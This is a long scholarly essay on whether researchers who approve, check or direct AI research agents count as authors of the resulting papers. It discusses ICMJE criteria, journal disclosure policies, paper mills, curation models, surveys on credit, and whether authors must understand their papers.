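Conferences have differed in how much AI use they ask authors to disclose. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model in their papers. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, asked in 2025 only about uses that were an important, original or non-standard part of the research method, and exempted writing and editing. Both rules would cover an agent that designed and ran the experiments. But if a researcher did the experiments and had an AI draft the whole text, only ICLR's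 rule would clearly require disclosure.

Authors also have to work out where to put the statement. Eleven of the orthopaedic and biomedical journals asked for it in the methods section, four in a separate section, and others in the cover letter or in several places. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, argues that the criteria for disclosure are also unclear, because journals exempt grammar checking but not revising or editing. Authors may also worry that reviewers will mark down a polished manuscript if they know AI helped with it.

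Some editors have tried to reassure researchers who use AI. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, explain that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal now require a disclosure statement in every published paper, but that there should be no "penalty" for using AI. PLOS makes a similar promise. Publishers that limit how much work can be delegated to AI cannot offer the same reassurance. If a researcher tells De Gruyter Brill that an agent generated a paper, the publisher has grounds to refuse it, while a researcher who does not disclose this may get the paper accepted.

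### Applying the ICMJE criteria to the standing example

ICMJE's criteria give a clear result for the approving and directing versions but not for the checking version.

| Criterion | Approving | Checking | Directing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Drafting or critical review | No | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Final approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement to be accountable | Yes, by agreeing | Yes, by agreeing | Yes, by agreeing |

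The approving researcher supplied a field and a budget. Under ICMJE rules, obtaining funding does not by itself qualify someone for authorship, and naming a field is far from conceiving or designing a study. The directing researcher contributed to both conception and design by choosing the question and changing the agent's course. These decisions concerned this particular study, so they went beyond "general supervision", which would not have been enough.

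The researcher who checks the agent's results is the hard case, because ICMJE does not say whether checking an existing analysis counts as contributing to it. Rerunning the code for the key results produces data, and comparing those data with the agent's figures is a form of analysis. But a referee who reran the same code would be doing much the same thing, and nobody would list the referee as an author.

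Whether checking a paper counts as contributing to it may depend on what the check finds. The AI Scientist's team discovered that the training and test data behind its successful paper overlapped. A researcher who found such a fault before submission and changed the paper's conclusions would have helped to interpret the data. An equally careful researcher who found nothing wrong would have a weaker claim to have contributed. The criterion concerns contributions to the work rather than the effort behind them, which seems unfair because the two researchers' effort and skill could be identical.

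In all three versions the agent drafts the text, so the researcher can meet the **drafting or critical review** criterion only by critically reviewing it. Reading a draft once and submitting it is not critical review in any ordinary sense, and it also falls short of ICMJE's separate instruction to review AI output carefully and edit it.

The checking and directing researchers studied the paper until they could defend it, so they must have examined its argument. The remaining doubt is whether they changed anything. Someone reviewing a draft critically could conclude that it needs no changes, but the instruction on AI output mentions editing as well as reviewing. An author who wanted to be safe would record the objections they considered and any corrections they made.

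**Final approval.** All three researchers approve the final version when they submit it. ICMJE does not say what a person must know before giving approval, so this criterion cannot distinguish between the researchers.

**Accountability.** All three can meet this criterion by agreeing to it. ICMJE requires authors to promise that they will ensure someone investigates and resolves any problem, but they need not investigate every problem themselves. The approving researcher could sincerely promise this while planning to hire an expert if a reader complained. But ICMJE also says the criteria reserve authorship for people who "can take responsibility for the work". "Can" suggests ability as well as willingness, although ICMJE does not explain how much ability an author needs.

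An author must meet all four criteria, so the approving researcher does not qualify. The agent cannot be an author either. ICMJE recommends naming contributors who don't meet all the criteria in the acknowledgements, but it gives no instructions for a paper where no one qualifies as an author.

### Is understanding a requirement?

None of ICMJE's four criteria mentions understanding. The word "understand" appears once in its guidance on authorship, where ICMJE wants credited authors to "understand their role" in taking responsibility. That means knowing what duties come with authorship, which the approving researcher could learn in a few minutes without knowing why the paper's claims hold.

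The *AI Policy* of the publisher John Benjamins, updated in November 2026, comes closer to an explicit requirement, but that requirement concerns the AI tool. The policy makes users responsible for understanding a tool's properties, limitations and fitness for the purpose, and for thorough quality control. A researcher could know that AI research agents sometimes invent results and still be unable to follow the statistics in a particular paper.

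ICMJE's new rule on data requires some competence. In collaborations between academics and people outside academia, at least one academic author must be capable of taking part in the analysis. The rule applies only to these collaborations, and one competent author is enough for the whole team.

Elsewhere, the rules at most imply that an author must understand the paper. The best support for this reading is the ICMJE criterion that an author can meet by critically reviewing the work for "important intellectual content". Someone who cannot follow an argument can correct the spelling or ask for a shorter introduction, but cannot judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A person who meets this criterion by reviewing must therefore understand at least some of the content. ICMJE does not say how much, and a specialist on a large team might review only the parts in their own field.

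Accountability is a weaker reason to require understanding. An author who understands the work can answer a reader's question more easily, but one who can find and pay a suitable expert may get it answered anyway. ICMJE accepts a similar division of knowledge among human co-authors, provided that each knows who is responsible for the other parts and has confidence in the integrity of those colleagues' contributions. An author may therefore rely on a statistician without being able to redo the statistics. If an agent did the statistics, no colleague has also agreed to answer for them, so the listed author has more reason to understand them personally. The criteria do not currently say this explicitly.

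### What a signed declaration shows

A signed declaration of responsibility shows that an author accepted a duty, but not that they could carry it out. This was already true of papers by people, although a person who had designed a study, analysed its data and drafted the paper would usually have learned enough to answer questions about it. An agent can do all of that work without its user learning much, and the approving researcher's signature would look the same as the directing researcher's.

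Professor Morgan-Thomas made a related criticism in a debate covered in Kozminski University's *Who is responsible for knowledge created with AI?*. In her view, the people who govern research should worry less about which tools researchers used and ask instead whether they can defend their claims. The review *Disclosure is not documentation* makes a practical criticism, finding that journals broadly agree on disclosure and human accountability but that their policies vary and are "only partly operationalized".

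Editors have mostly replied by restating the duty or asking for more information. The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, prohibited some uses of AI in its August 2026 guidance and published a table of acceptable and unacceptable uses. According to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), the network's editors reaffirmed that authors are responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, whether a person or an AI produced it. This makes it clear whom to ask when something is wrong, but it doesn't address the complaint that the person may be unable to answer.

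ICMJE says editors may ask which authors had access to the data and took part in the analysis, and that the corresponding author should be available to answer criticism after publication. PLOS asks how authors evaluated AI output, which gives reviewers something to examine before publication. These answers are better evidence than a signature, though an author could exaggerate or have an agent write them.

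Another response is to have authors do the writing themselves. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI as Reader, Author, and Reviewer* (2025), a panellist named Dahl argued for this because writing is how authors learn about their research. The argument supports restrictions like the Goettingen journal's, but writing is not the only way to learn. The checking researcher drafted nothing but has studied the paper until able to defend it, and some authors who draft every word still rely on analyses they couldn't explain.

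Journals could examine authors directly, but editors are already short of time. The editors and publishers on the 2026 panel expected submissions to grow until there were too few people to handle them promptly. *PLOS ONE* alone published 18,300 articles in 2025 and accepted about a quarter of what it received. Speaking briefly with one author per accepted paper would mean about 350 conversations a week.

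## Is directing an agent a way of writing the paper?

Directing an agent can make someone an author under the current rules and the source of some of the paper's ideas, but it doesn't mean they chose the words. The main argument for counting such a person as an author is that they are like a senior academic who guides a junior colleague, while the main argument against is that they are like someone who buys a finished paper and then studies it. Which comparison fits depends mostly on how much the person decided before the content was settled.

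### The senior-author argument

*Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes two imaginary professors. Professor Smith has a large grant and employs a postdoc called Charlie. She gives him the basic idea for a thesis, a rough structure for the argument and some representative citations. Charlie drafts the paper, Smith criticises it, and Charlie makes the changes she asks for. She then checks the argument and the citations, decides that the paper contributes something to the field, and adds her name as senior author. Professor Jones does the same with a language model in place of the postdoc. When she submits the paper, she lists herself as sole author and includes a statement of what she and the model each did.

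The argument is short:

1. Smith counts as an author of her paper.
2. Anyone who accepts Smith as an author has to accept Jones as well.
3. So Jones counts as an author of hers.

Professor Smith meets all four ICMJE criteria for authorship without writing a word, because she supplied the idea and reviewed the draft critically. The argument that Professor Jones is therefore also an author depends on the two having made the same contribution. Hurshman and colleagues allow that both might give the same instructions, get the same draft back and make the same comments. If authorship depends on what a person contributed, it should not matter whether the assistant was a person or an AI.

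Jones must supply the idea, supervise the drafting, engage critically with the text and vet it. Hurshman and colleagues call her role "minimal senior authorship", minimal because she may write none of the words. She may still work hard, and a graduate student could fill the role as well as a professor. Brian Earp, one of the four authors, put a similar case more tentatively at a bioethics conference that December. In the abstract for *Doing ethics with AI* (Earp, 2025), the human makes some edits, and Earp asks both whether this person qualifies as an author and whether they should.

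Hurshman and colleagues argue that a journal could not justify a ban on writing papers this way by claiming that Jones isn't an author. They do not recommend the practice, and a journal might have good reasons to forbid it, such as protecting jobs for junior researchers.

One objection to treating a person who directs an agent as an author is that an author must write at least some of the text. A reply is that authorship in research is a technical notion, and that this rule would exclude thousands of people who collected data for a 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccines, which has over 15,000 authors. This reply may not apply to poetry and fiction, where the choice of words is a large part of the work. Writing the words down is also not enough to make someone an author. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) points out that nobody becomes the author of the Bible by copying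 it.

Another objection is that Smith was mentoring a colleague, while Jones was working alone. Hurshman and colleagues agree that mentoring is valuable and treat its loss as a reason against using a model, but that loss doesn't change what Jones contributed to the paper.

Language models make mistakes that a good postdoc would not, and a model cannot answer for its part of the work as Charlie the postdoc can. Jones therefore has to check more than Smith does, and may have to vouch for every part of the paper. Hurshman and colleagues conclude that her contribution may in some sense be "more authorial" than Smith's. This is true of accountability, and probably of understanding, but checking work does not make Jones its source. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses AI-assisted research in information theory, argues that human verification of a proof "does not change the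 origin of the argument".

The last objection comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of communication, in which speakers mean something by intending their audience to recognise their intention. A language model arguably has no such intentions, so perhaps nobody authored its text. Hurshman and colleagues suggest that Jones supplies the intention when she reviews the draft and approves it as what she wants to say. Her approval explains well how she becomes Goffman's principal, the person committed to the words. It does less to show that she wrote them, since a politician approves a speechwriter's draft in the same way.

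### When the agent also does the research

Smith and Jones both begin with a thesis. In a bioethics paper, the thesis and the argument for it are most of the content. But the main finding of an experimental paper is usually unknown until someone has run the experiments, so the directing researcher in the standing example can give the agent a question but not the answer.

We can extend the argument to this case by changing what the postdoc does. Suppose Smith gives Charlie a question, and Charlie designs and runs 40 experiments. She looks at his results along the way and sends him back when he goes wrong. He drafts the paper and she checks it thoroughly. Many laboratories would list Smith last on the by-line, and ICMJE's criteria would allow it. If that is right, a researcher who directs an agent is an author too, even though the agent produced all the findings.

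The checking version is harder to defend with the senior-author argument. In the equivalent case, a postdoc would pick the question, run the experiments and draft the paper, and Smith would then rerun the key results, study the paper and ask for her name on it. Colleagues would thank her for a careful internal review, but many would regard her as a guest author. She also fails Hurshman and colleagues' condition about supplying the idea. The approving researcher fails both that condition and the one about critical engagement. So the argument supports only one of the three versions of the example.

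A real paper comes close to that version. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) reports experiments on whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopts false claims. Justin Bronder, the sole author, chose the research questions, made the final decisions on design and interpretation, and reviewed the evidence. OpenAI's ChatGPT Sol 5.6 served as "research architect", coordinated the implementation and drafted the paper, while Claude models criticised it and checked the statistics. These systems are described in the contribution statement as "full research participants" but are not listed as authors.

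A professor who had done what Bronder did, with people in place of the models, would normally be an author, but so would those people. Hurshman and colleagues notice the same oddity in their example. Jones appears to be both first and last author of her paper, while Smith, who did the same work, is only the last author of hers. They see this as a practical reason to list the model on the by-line, though they do not commit to a policy.

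The oddity also shows that the argument proves little about writing, since its conclusion is only that Jones is *an* author. If someone asked who wrote Smith's paper, the natural answer would be that Charlie wrote it and Smith supervised. The argument's premise is that the two professors should be treated alike, so the answer for Jones should be that the model wrote her paper and she supervised.

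Origination is less clear-cut, because the amount of directing is a poor guide to its importance. *From Formulation to Articulation* notes that a short lemma, a minor result used to prove a larger one, may overcome the main obstacle to a theorem, and that a largely AI-generated argument may depend on one crucial human correction. A researcher who told an agent once that it was measuring the wrong thing might have contributed more than one who sent it a hundred messages about the figures.

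*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes giving an AI system substantive credit for a discovery if the system generated the essential new hypothesis, designed the decisive experiment or proof, and produced the central interpretation, and if the discovery probably would not have happened without it. The agent in the standing example could meet all these conditions in the approving and checking versions. In the directing version, the researcher might earn part of that credit by asking a good question or making a well-timed correction. Deciding how much would require the prompts, the intermediate hypotheses and a record of when the researcher intervened.

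### Is senior authorship a sound precedent?

Hurshman and colleagues conclude that research fields must either accept Jones as an author or revise their criteria, in which case many people who now count as authors will probably lose that status. Because this argument rests on consistency, someone who thinks Jones did too little to be an author can instead conclude that Smith did too little as well.

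Senior authorship gives some reasons for suspicion. Boyle put only his own name on experiments that his assistants had carried out. ICMJE's criteria do not specify what counts as a "substantial" contribution, and Hurshman and colleagues acknowledge that people can exploit the vagueness. Still, the arrangement between Smith and Charlie seems fair, largely because Charlie's name is on the paper. In fields where the senior author is listed last, readers assume the first author did most of the work and the last supervised it. If Smith removed Charlie's name, she would be hiding a ghost author, and few people would defend her.

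Jones has a good reason to leave the model off her by-line, since it cannot be accountable. But her readers then can't learn from the by-line what Smith's readers learned from Charlie's name. They have to learn it from her statement about AI use, and a statement at the end of a paper informs readers less well than a name under the title.

Disclosure may not be enough for a person who did less than Jones. Ryan (2026), in *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output*, considers a scholar who simply submits an AI-generated text and lists themselves as author. Ryan calls this a false claim, or at least a very misleading one, because the scholar did not do the research, and being open about the text's origin "doesn't change that". Ryan still wants journals to publish such work, since good prompts often take real knowledge of a field. Ryan proposes a new type of article, the Research-Discovery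 Report, in which the scholar is the author of a report on how they obtained the research from a model, including the prompts they used.

This neatly makes the by-line true, because the scholar claims only to have reported a discovery, not to have made it. An agent could draft the report too, but the person would at least be reporting on their own actions.

In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Udo Schuklenk (2026), a philosopher who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century, says editors should stop asking who wrote a manuscript. Schuklenk mentions authors who submit two or three full-length manuscripts a week, and doubts that any editor can find out how they produced them. Schuklenk thinks journals need a guarantor, an identifiable person who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who suffers the professional consequences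 if they aren't. On this view, anyone who has reviewed and fact-checked an AI-drafted manuscript can be its guarantor, and funders and hiring committees can investigate who deserves the credit if they want to.

Schuklenk deliberately limits the proposal to accountability, leaving out the question of who originated the paper. The guarantor's duty applies however the paper was produced, so a person who had bought it could also accept that duty.

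### The purchase argument

A paper mill is a business that produces fake research papers and sells them to scientists. According to a study that the mathematician Eric Dolores-Cuenca cites, mills account for at least 2% of all submissions. In *A new type of paper mill* (2026), Dolores-Cuenca warns that AI could lead to mills whose papers are correct. A company would train one program to recognise important mathematical questions and generate them in bulk. Other programs would try to solve them, and even a low success rate would yield publishable results. Agents would write these up, software that checks formal proofs could filter out the mistakes, and the company would sell authorship of the papers.

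Parts of a scheme for selling AI-written papers already exist. Dolores-Cuenca lists seven systems that work on mathematical problems, and some systems of this kind need only a description of the problem. Several experts Dolores-Cuenca consulted thought the whole scheme plausible within a few years and could not think of a way for journals to detect it. Peer review does not establish whether the person submitting a paper bought it, or even whether they know what is in it. Software that detects AI-written text would not help either, because a buyer can rewrite the paper. The papers would add to knowledge, but the buyers would get jobs, promotions and grants on false grounds.

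In a reply to the post, quoted by the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), Giovanni Mongardi argues more generally that nobody can claim authorship of results in a world where AI proves them. He reasons that everybody condemns buying a finished paper, even if the buyer then rewrites it and learns its content, while some people accept giving a known question to a language model, understanding the answer and writing it down. He argues that it would be impossible to distinguish between the two.

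One can set the argument out like Hurshman and colleagues':

1. Someone who buys a finished paper and learns its content is not its author.
2. Someone who prompts a model for a paper and learns its content has contributed no more to it than the buyer.
3. Therefore, the person who prompted the model is not its author.

"Impossible to distinguish" could mean that outsiders cannot tell which of the two a mathematician did, or that the two do not differ in any way that matters. Mongardi's wording fits the first reading better, but on that reading the conclusion is too strong, because an honest claim can be true even if nobody else can check it. Still, if mathematicians cannot tell honest claims from false ones, they have less reason to trust any of them, which is a problem when jobs are awarded on the basis of by-lines. Only the second reading threatens the senior-author argument, which then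 depends on finding a difference that matters between the buyer and Jones.

### What could separate directing from buying

A paper mill's customer lies about where the paper came from, while Jones discloses the model's role. This makes a large moral difference, but it doesn't explain why the customer isn't the author. A customer who added a note saying "I bought this paper from a company and have studied it carefully" would be honest but still wouldn't be the author. Someone who prompts a model without disclosing it deceives readers much as an ordinary paper mill customer does.

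Traditional paper mills employ people to write, and their customers take credit for those people's work. When an agent produces the paper, there is hardly ever an uncredited human writer. But this doesn't always distinguish prompting an agent from buying a paper, because in the mill that Dolores-Cuenca describes, AI does the research and the writing. That mill's customers would take no more credit from a human writer than Jones does, and they would still not be authors.

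Being able to redo the work is good evidence that a person understands a paper, but it doesn't show that they wrote it, because they could have acquired the ability after the paper was finished. Someone who buys a proof and learns it thoroughly can reproduce it on a blackboard. Mathematics students often do this with textbook theorems, and nobody calls them the authors. A buyer who was good enough to find the proof unaided still isn't its author, because they didn't find it. Rerunning the agent shows even less, since anyone with the same prompt and budget could do that.

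The most promising difference is control over the content. A customer who picks a finished paper from a catalogue has no influence on what it says. Jones supplied the thesis and the structure, and the paper would have been different if she had supplied others. Mongardi's example of prompting is much closer to the catalogue case, because the person contributes only an already known question that anybody else could have asked.

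A customer who orders a paper to specification, provides the thesis and sends back drafts also has control, and contributes as much to the content as Smith does. Paying for help can't disqualify the customer, since Smith's grant pays for Charlie. The customer does wrong by concealing the person who did the rest. If they listed that person as first author, they would be in much the same position as Smith.

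A person who controls the content before it is settled has some claim to have originated it. Being honest about what they didn't control keeps readers from taking the by-line to mean more than that.

| Case | Influence on the content before it was settled | Does the paper credit or disclose the rest of the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer choosing a finished paper | None | No |
| Customer ordering to specification | Thesis, structure, revisions | No |
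| Smith, with a postdoc | Thesis, structure, revisions | Yes, on the by-line |
| Jones, with a model | Thesis, structure, revisions | Yes, in a statement |
| Mongardi's user of a model | A known question | Not specified |
| Approving researcher | Field and budget | Depends on the disclosure statement |
| Checking researcher | Field and budget, plus any errors they corrected | Depends on the disclosure statement |
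| Directing researcher | Question and corrections of course | Depends on the disclosure statement |

A researcher who checks an agent's paper is much like an honest buyer of a paper. Both receive a paper whose question and findings came from elsewhere, and both work hard to understand it. The researcher starts the process and pays for it, but so does a customer who asks a paper mill for "something on neural networks". Checking distinguishes the researcher from the buyer only if it leads to changes in the paper.

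### The author as curator

The philosopher Tiegue Vieira Rodrigues gives more credit to the person who selects and checks. *Agency and Epistemic Integrity in Distant Writing* (Rodrigues, 2025) builds on Luciano Floridi's idea of "distant writing", in which a person designs and guides a text that a language model composes. Rodrigues describes the author of such a text as a curator. A museum curator selects and arranges objects to make an exhibition with a meaning of its own, whereas an editor refines work that somebody else has conceived and a supervisor guides another agent's work.

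The curator needs three kinds of knowledge. The first is practical skill with prompts. In Rodrigues' example, asking a model to "talk about free will" will get a generic summary, whereas asking for a compatibilist reply to a specific objection by the philosopher Derk Pereboom requires a good knowledge of the debate. The second is the judgement to see, for instance, whether a fluent paragraph on Kant misrepresents him. The third is knowledge of the subject, which the author uses to check what the model produces.

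In a 2026 article, Rodrigues used Ernest Sosa's theory of knowledge to develop this into the Apt Curation Model. Sosa compares forming a belief with shooting an arrow. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shoots skilfully, and apt if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. A skilful shot that the wind blows off course and then back is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hits the target by luck. According to Rodrigues, an AI-assisted text can be an apt performance by its human author if it is good because of the author's competence. The author exercises that competence by designing the text, refining it in dialogue with the model, verifying the output and combining the parts into a whole.

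One objection is that a good text might be the result of luck, since nobody can see how a language model arrives at its sentences. Rodrigues replies that the curator's skills still amount to responsible engagement with the text. This is convincing where the curator can check the product directly, as a mathematician can by verifying a proof line by line without knowing how the model found it.

On this model, the approving researcher's performance isn't apt, because if the paper is correct, that has nothing to do with any skill of theirs. The checking researcher does better, since their competence explains why a *sound* paper was submitted, but it doesn't explain why the paper has the findings it has. Rodrigues' own analogy suggests as much, because a curator authors an exhibition without painting the pictures.

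Rodrigues disagrees, treating a language model as an instrument like a telescope, where the credit for finding a new moon goes to the astronomer. But an AI research agent can do the equivalent of choosing where to look, interpreting the spots of light and drafting the announcement, none of which a telescope does. Even if the agent understands nothing, as Rodrigues holds, it doesn't follow that its user came up with the findings. The instrument view also fits philosophical essays, which Rodrigues mostly discusses, better than experimental work, because a detailed prompt for an essay can contain much of the argument.

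Mollema (2026), in *The Apt Curation Model and the Need for More Conceptual Ethics*, praises the model but asks why we should adopt this concept of an author over others. Mollema treats the model as a proposal for how to use the word "author", to be weighed against our other goals in calling people authors. A journal that wants somebody competent to answer for each paper has good reason to accept curators as authors, but a hiring committee that wants to know who can produce new ideas has reason to prefer a narrower concept.

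### How people judge guided work

Two experiments have tested how people assign authorship when someone gets help with writing, and they bear directly on the premise that Smith and Jones should be treated alike. In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2024) asked 602 participants about a human author who received a low, medium or high level of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI, making six scenarios in all.

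The amount of help the human received affected how far participants regarded the human as the novel's author and creator, and how responsible they thought the human was for it. Whether the helper was a person or an AI made no difference to these judgements, as the senior-author argument predicts. But participants attributed more authorship, creatorship and responsibility to a human assistant than to an AI that had done the same, and thought it more important to disclose a human assistant's help.

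Fiction is an awkward test of the argument because Hurshman and colleagues exempt it. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, instead studied workplace writing, including academic writing. They surveyed 155 employees of their own company, a multinational technology firm. Participants imagined writing a text with either an AI system (77 people) or a human colleague (78 people) and decided how to divide the credit for various contributions. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) through 0 (equal authorship) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

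| What the partner did | Mean score, AI partner | Mean score, human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turned the participant's notes and ideas into cohesive writing | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Wrote the complete text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Wrote the complete text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

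The AI usually got less credit than a colleague for the same work, though the differences were not statistically significant for new ideas, working from notes or writing the text unasked. Since the scale divides a fixed amount of credit, giving less to the AI meant keeping more for oneself. Formosa and colleagues asked about the author and the assistant separately, which may be why their human author got no more credit when the helper was an AI rather than a person.

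When the participant merely prompted the AI for a complete text, the average score was 1.85, though answers varied widely. A score of 2 meant that the AI was the primary author and the participant deserved only an acknowledgement. Jones's case is closer to the one in which the partner works from the participant's notes, where the average was almost exactly equal authorship. Neither result supports the idea that people see the person directing an AI as the only author.

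Participants also gave an AI more credit when it wrote the complete text without being asked than when it did so on request (2.48 versus 1.85). One participant explained that the AI would not have written the article "without my drive in the process". A paper mill's customer or a funding agency could truthfully say the same. Starting a project is too common a contribution to make someone an author of the paper unless they also influence the result.

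These numbers warrant caution. Almost a third of the participants developed, designed or studied generative AI as part of their jobs. The scenarios were also brief, and their use of "you" and "your partner" may have encouraged people to favour themselves. Neither experiment described an agent that picked a research question or ran experiments.

Opinions about disclosure also differ across studies. *Perceptions and detection of AI use in manuscript preparation for academic journals* surveyed academics and found no significant difference between ChatGPT and a human research assistant in how many respondents thought authors should report help with grammar or rewriting. Formosa and colleagues' participants cared more about disclosing human help than AI help. The kind of help may explain the different results, since correcting an academic's grammar is a smaller contribution than helping to write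 a novel.

People's claims about their own work are less reliable still. *Authorship Drift* (2026) reviews research that found differences between how much authorship people claimed and how much they had contributed. In experiments by Draxler and others, described by He and colleagues, people wrote postcards with help. When the text was AI-generated, participants did not consider themselves its authors, but they were less likely to declare an AI's involvement than another person's. Srivastava's feeling of owning a paper that Claude had largely drafted was no doubt sincere, but it doesn't establish how much of the paper was Srivastava's.

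Whether a by-line misleads does depend on what readers take it to mean, and their expectations may change slowly. Leah Henrickson and Leo Leppänen ran an international survey about computer authorship in 2017 and 2018 and repeated it in 2024 and 2025, after language models had become common. According to UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* (2026), they found only minor change, and people still saw authorship as centred on humans. If readers continue to assume that a sole author did most of the research, Jones's by-line will mislead many of them until they reach her disclosure statement. A survey could measure this directly by showing journal readers such a by-line and asking what they thought the named person had done.

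## Must an author understand the paper?

People can come up with a paper's main idea, or take responsibility for the paper, without understanding why all its claims hold, as they have in large human collaborations for decades. But in a well-run team, somebody accountable understands each part of the work. The sole listed author of an agent-written paper has no such colleagues, so if they don't understand a part, no accountable person does. This is the best reason to require a sole author to understand the paper, and it applies even if understanding isn't what makes someone an author.

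### What understanding is

Suppose a colleague tells a researcher that a neural network's high score is misleading because many of the test examples also appeared in its training data. If the colleague is reliable, the researcher now knows that the score is misleading and knows the reason, but may still not understand it. Someone who understood it could predict that the score will probably fall once the duplicates are removed, explain why a handful of duplicates among a million examples would hardly matter, and recognise the same fault in a study of medical scans.

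According to the philosopher Alison Hills, understanding why a claim is true requires grasping how the claim is connected to the reason for it. A person who grasps this connection can explain the claim, infer it from the reason, and do the same in similar cases with different details. Memorising a correct explanation provides none of these abilities. Philosophers widely agree that someone could recite an explanation perfectly without understanding it, although they disagree about which kinds of reasoning are essential to understanding.

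Authors understand their papers to different degrees. An author may be able to explain why an experiment came out as it did but be unable to predict what a larger sample would show, or may understand the experiments but not the statistics. A rule that authors must understand their papers would therefore have to specify which claims they must understand, and how well.

Catherine Elgin's account covers more than single claims and their reasons. In *True Enough* (2017), she points out that scientists rely on models and idealisations that they know to be false. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of astronomers who calculate the planets' motion as if each planet were a point with no size. Elgin calls such devices "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that they are a central part of scientific understanding, so not everything in that understanding has to be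 true. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), she adds that scientists often ought to leave details out, because too much information hides the patterns they are looking for.

If Elgin is right, understanding a paper includes knowing what its simplifications leave out and whether the omissions matter. This is a demanding test for anyone who signs an agent's work. The agents in the shadow evaluations abandoned ideas after small tests on artificial data. Such data can be a useful simplification, but only someone who understands the problem can judge whether an idea's failure on it is evidence about the real case.

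Philosophers also disagree about whether one can understand something that is false. But a rule that authors must understand their papers can't require the main claim to be true, because then every mistaken paper would have no author. For authorship it is enough to grasp the case for the claim, including what evidence supports it and what would count against it, and a competent author can do that even if the claim turns out to be wrong.

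### From assertion to understanding

The argument for requiring understanding begins with the fact that research papers consist largely of assertions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes assertion as putting forward a proposition that the speaker represents as true. *Authorship and ChatGPT* (van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker, 2024) argues that a person who asserts something also takes responsibility for its truth. Following William Alston, it understands taking responsibility as laying oneself open to blame if the claim turns out to be false. ChatGPT cannot do this, so on the paper's view it produces sentences that look like assertions but asserts nothing. This is one of the paper's reasons for denying that ChatGPT is an author.

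Van Woudenberg and colleagues also argue that people need the concept of an author partly to identify who must be able to explain and justify what a text says. A teacher puzzled by a passage in a student's essay can ask the student what it means. If ChatGPT produced the essay, there may be nobody who can explain the passage.

Applied to people who sign papers, these ideas lead to a simple argument:

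1. Publishing a claim under one's name is a way of asserting it.
2. Anyone who asserts a claim takes on a duty to give reasons for it when challenged.
3. Giving reasons for a research claim takes understanding.
4. So an author must understand the claims in the paper.

The "must" in the conclusion could mean that a person who doesn't understand a paper isn't its author, or that they are its author but have failed in a duty. The argument supports only the claim about duty, because people who break a norm of assertion have usually still asserted something. We blame liars, for example, for asserting what they don't believe.

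Van Woudenberg and colleagues discuss a stricter view, on which people who don't try to find out whether a claim is true haven't asserted it. On that view, the researcher in the running example, who read the agent's draft once and submitted it, may have asserted very little. A reader who found a mistake would then have no one to blame for asserting it. This lets the researcher off too lightly, because the reader's complaint would be that the researcher signed the paper carelessly.

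Their account of how people take over existing texts also suggests that an author needn't understand the text. Following the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, they hold that someone who appropriates words can become their author without having composed them. A greetings card with the words "You can do it!" encourages nobody while it sits in a shop, but once a friend signs and sends it, the friend is encouraging the recipient. Similarly, they say, a text from ChatGPT has no author until somebody adopts it as their own and accepts the responsibilities that come with it.

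Signing a greeting card takes very little understanding, because the recipient mainly wants to know that the sender means it. Readers of a research paper also want reasons, so an author who adopts a paper as their own accepts a responsibility to provide them. An author who doesn't understand the paper may be unable to do that.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that giving reasons requires understanding. Someone asked why a result holds could answer that the team's statistician ran the test and is very reliable. This is a good reason to believe the result, and a person can give it without understanding any statistics. Much of human science depends on reasons of this kind.

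### Papers that no single author could justify

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) examined a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported how readily high-energy light produces a short-lived kind of particle. According to William Bugg, one of the 99, building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about another 50. Five groups in different places then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 of the events they were looking for. One group spent about 60 person-years on its share, about a third of the data.

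No one person could have done all this, and Hardwig adds that many authors of such a paper won't know how a given number in it was reached. The few people who drafted the text knew the data best, but they may not have understood the whole experiment. All 99 authors were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to physical theory that the results might have required.

Hardwig argued that these physicists were nonetheless behaving rationally. If a person has good reason to think that an expert has good evidence for a claim, that can be good reason to believe it, even if the person couldn't follow the evidence. People who insisted on judging everything for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Experts rely on one another in the same way whenever they cite a result they haven't checked.

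The physicists might know the final result through a series of such relationships. One knows how the equipment behaved and another knows what the photographs show. A third knows only that the first two are trustworthy and that their findings together imply the published figure. Hardwig saw two ways to describe this. Either people can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community knows it and no individual does. He left the choice to the reader, though he thought the second might be easier to accept because it keeps the old connection between knowledge and understanding.

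Both options undermine the argument from assertion, at least if that argument requires each author to understand the whole paper. If people can know things vicariously, an author can properly assert a result on a colleague's word. If only the community knows, the understanding belongs to the team, and no member needs to have all of it.

Hardwig returned to the subject in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), where he asked what makes it reasonable to take a colleague's word. The colleague has to be honest, careful and realistic about how much they know, as well as competent. Scientific knowledge therefore depends partly on the character of scientists, which other scientists often have to take on trust.

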